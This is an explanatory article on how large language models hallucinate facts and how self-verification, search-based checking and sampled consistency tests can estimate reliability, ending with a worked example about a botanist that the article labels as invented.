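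Researchers first tried having the model check its own answers from memory. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the model draft an answer, write questions to test the draft, answer those questions and then revise the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born.

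An early Llama model answered 56 requests for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. Without checking, 17% of the names it listed were right. When it then answered questions that checked its draft, this rose to 29% with the draft in view and 36% with the draft hidden. Much of the gain came from shorter lists. With the draft hidden, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

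Almost two thirds of the remaining names were still wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a model that checks itself without outside information may confirm its own mistakes. This is a serious weakness for obscure facts, because the model may also lack the answers to the test questions.

Search-based checkers compare each claim with outside sources instead. SAFE, introduced in 2024, splits a long answer into claims and looks for support with Google Search. *FactAlign* (2024) used a similar checker that searched only Wikipedia. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The topics were well documented, so Wikipedia would probably be a poorer substitute for Google Search when checking claims about obscure people.

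A checker also needs the option to abstain. When Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking, they let the checker abstain if a fact was too vague. In a small sample that people reviewed, nearly all of its "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts were right, but that accuracy excludes the facts it declined to judge.

### How search-equipped models still go wrong

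Asking a chatbot to search is easier than looking something up yourself, but it is less reliable. *Look It Up* tested four models in August 2026, allowing up to two searches per question. Of the questions, 783 were about settled facts from before the models' training ended, and the other 288 were about facts that had changed since then, such as who runs a company, so the models had to search.

| Model | Settled facts, no search: correct | Settled facts, search available: correct | Changed facts, search available: correct | Changed facts: searched |
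|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 93.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 91.0% |

Search helped every model with settled facts and rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On facts that had changed, the models did much better when a program searched Google for the question and gave them a summary of the top two results than when they made their own search decisions. With the program, accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The two methods used different search engines, so the models' search decisions may account for only part of the gap.

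When a model searched for a settled fact and still got it wrong, a poor search query caused 50% to 60% of the errors, such as one that left out a key name. For a little-known person with a common name, a query that leaves out the profession could easily bring up someone else. Misreading a good source was the least common cause, at 11% to 17%.

Search also made the models overconfident. The average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence and its accuracy on settled facts grew from 8 to 21 points. Running a test set without search therefore can't show how reliable a model is with search.

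Some models don't search when they should. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave models a search tool and asked them about facts from two days of news in November 2025, after their training had ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of these questions, but Mistral Small searched on only 20%. When Mistral Small didn't search, it usually chose the answer "not enough information".

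GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time when the question contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", and 82% of the time otherwise. For Mistral Small, the figures were 34% and 2%. The models didn't all receive the same instructions, so the comparison between them is rough. A question about a nineteenth-century botanist contains no hint of recent news, so it makes sense to tell the model explicitly to search.

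Even when a model searches, it may not open the pages it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier. Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches.

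In a wider test with fixed search results, answers based only on the short extracts in the results list were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Weaker models also tended to open fewer pages, which may explain part of the difference. In a more direct test, Gemma 4 31B accepted an outdated claim about a sportsperson in 14 of 50 cases when it had to search, but in none when the researchers put the right Wikipedia page in the prompt.

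These tests were about facts that had changed, and a botanist's birth year won't change. But a model that reads only the extracts could still miss the line showing that a page is about someone else. HalluHard also found that sources cited after a search often didn't support the claim. The safest approach is to open the cited page and find the sentence that supports the claim, or paste the page into the prompt and ask the question again.

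### When there is no source to check

Some facts aren't online, such as a birth year recorded only in a parish register, and others were never written down. Searching can make a model worse at handling these cases. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions with an answer, but less likely to abstain on questions without one. The models abstained more often when the search results contained evidence that there was no answer. OpenAI similarly points out that training a model on tests that reward guessing still encourages it to guess when its search fails.

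If no source turns up, the user must either use the answer or leave it out. The matched test set can still help with that decision, but its percentages will probably be too high because every fact in it had a source, which made the model more likely to have learned it.

The confidence you need in a recalled fact also rises quickly with the harm it could do if it were wrong. If a false statement about a living person would do 999 times as much harm as a true one would do good, the answer needs a 99.9% chance of being right. Showing that a model is this reliable would take about 3,000 test answers without a mistake, so an unverified recollection is not good enough for such a statement.

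A recalled fact needs much less confidence when it is only a lead for a search. Suppose a correct name would save a researcher an hour and a wrong one would waste five minutes. Then c is 5 ÷ 60, and the name is worth trying if it has more than about an 8% chance of being right. A recollection may also help someone decide which archive to visit first, or remind them of a name they would recognise. The main danger is that it later appears in finished text as if someone had checked it, so it should be labelled "unverified" or similar from the start.

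### A worked case: an invented botanist

Everything in this case is invented, including the botanist, the model's answers and the test results.

A museum volunteer cataloguing pressed mosses that Josiah Pellworth collected in Yorkshire in the 1860s wants to add his birth year and the post he held in 1865. A wrong entry would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, so c is 4. The sources are slow to search, so a look-up carries a penalty of 0.75 points. A recalled answer is then better than a look-up if it has more than an 85% chance of being right (1 − 0.75 ÷ 5). If no source turns up, the recalled answer is worth using if that chance is above 80%.

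With search off, the volunteer asks, "What post did the botanist Josiah Pellworth, who collected mosses in Yorkshire, hold in 1865? Give only your best guess." In a separate prompt, the volunteer asks for his birth year in the same way. The volunteer runs each prompt in ten new conversations.

| Question | Ten answers |
|---|---|
| Post in 1865 | Curator of a botanic garden in Hull (9), lecturer in Leeds (1) |
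| Birth year | 1823 (5), 1826 (2), 1821 (1), 1828 (1), 1831 (1) |

For the test set, the volunteer picks 100 other collectors at random from the ones museum staff have already researched. The volunteer asks for each collector's post and birth year, which makes 200 questions, and asks each question in ten new conversations too. The table shows how often the most common answer was right.

| Matching answers out of ten | Posts: correct | Birth years: correct |
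|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 44 of 45 (98%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| 6 to 8 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| 5 or fewer | 9 of 25 (36%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The answer about Pellworth's post appeared nine times, and 98% of similar test answers were right. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be as low as about 90%, which is still above 85%. The collectors in the test set may be slightly better documented than Pellworth, but the margin above 85% leaves some room for that. The volunteer enters the post and marks it as unverified.

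The most common birth year, 1823, appeared only five times, so it has about a 24% chance of being right. The volunteer looks it up. (Even nine matching answers might not have been enough for a birth year. With only 22 test answers in that group, the true precision could be as low as 74%.)

A search for the full name first finds a nurseryman in Kent who was born in 1823. He died in 1859, before anyone collected the mosses, so he is a different Josiah Pellworth. Adding "moss" and "Yorkshire" to the search brings up an obituary in a local naturalists' journal. It describes the moss collection and gives 1826 as the year of birth, so the volunteer enters 1826. The obituary also mentions the post in Hull, so the volunteer removes the "unverified" label.

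Without the obituary, the volunteer would have left the birth year blank, because 24% is far below 80%. Nine of the ten answers fall in the 1820s, so "born in the 1820s" might have been reliable enough to use. To find out, the volunteer would have had to regrade the test answers by decade.
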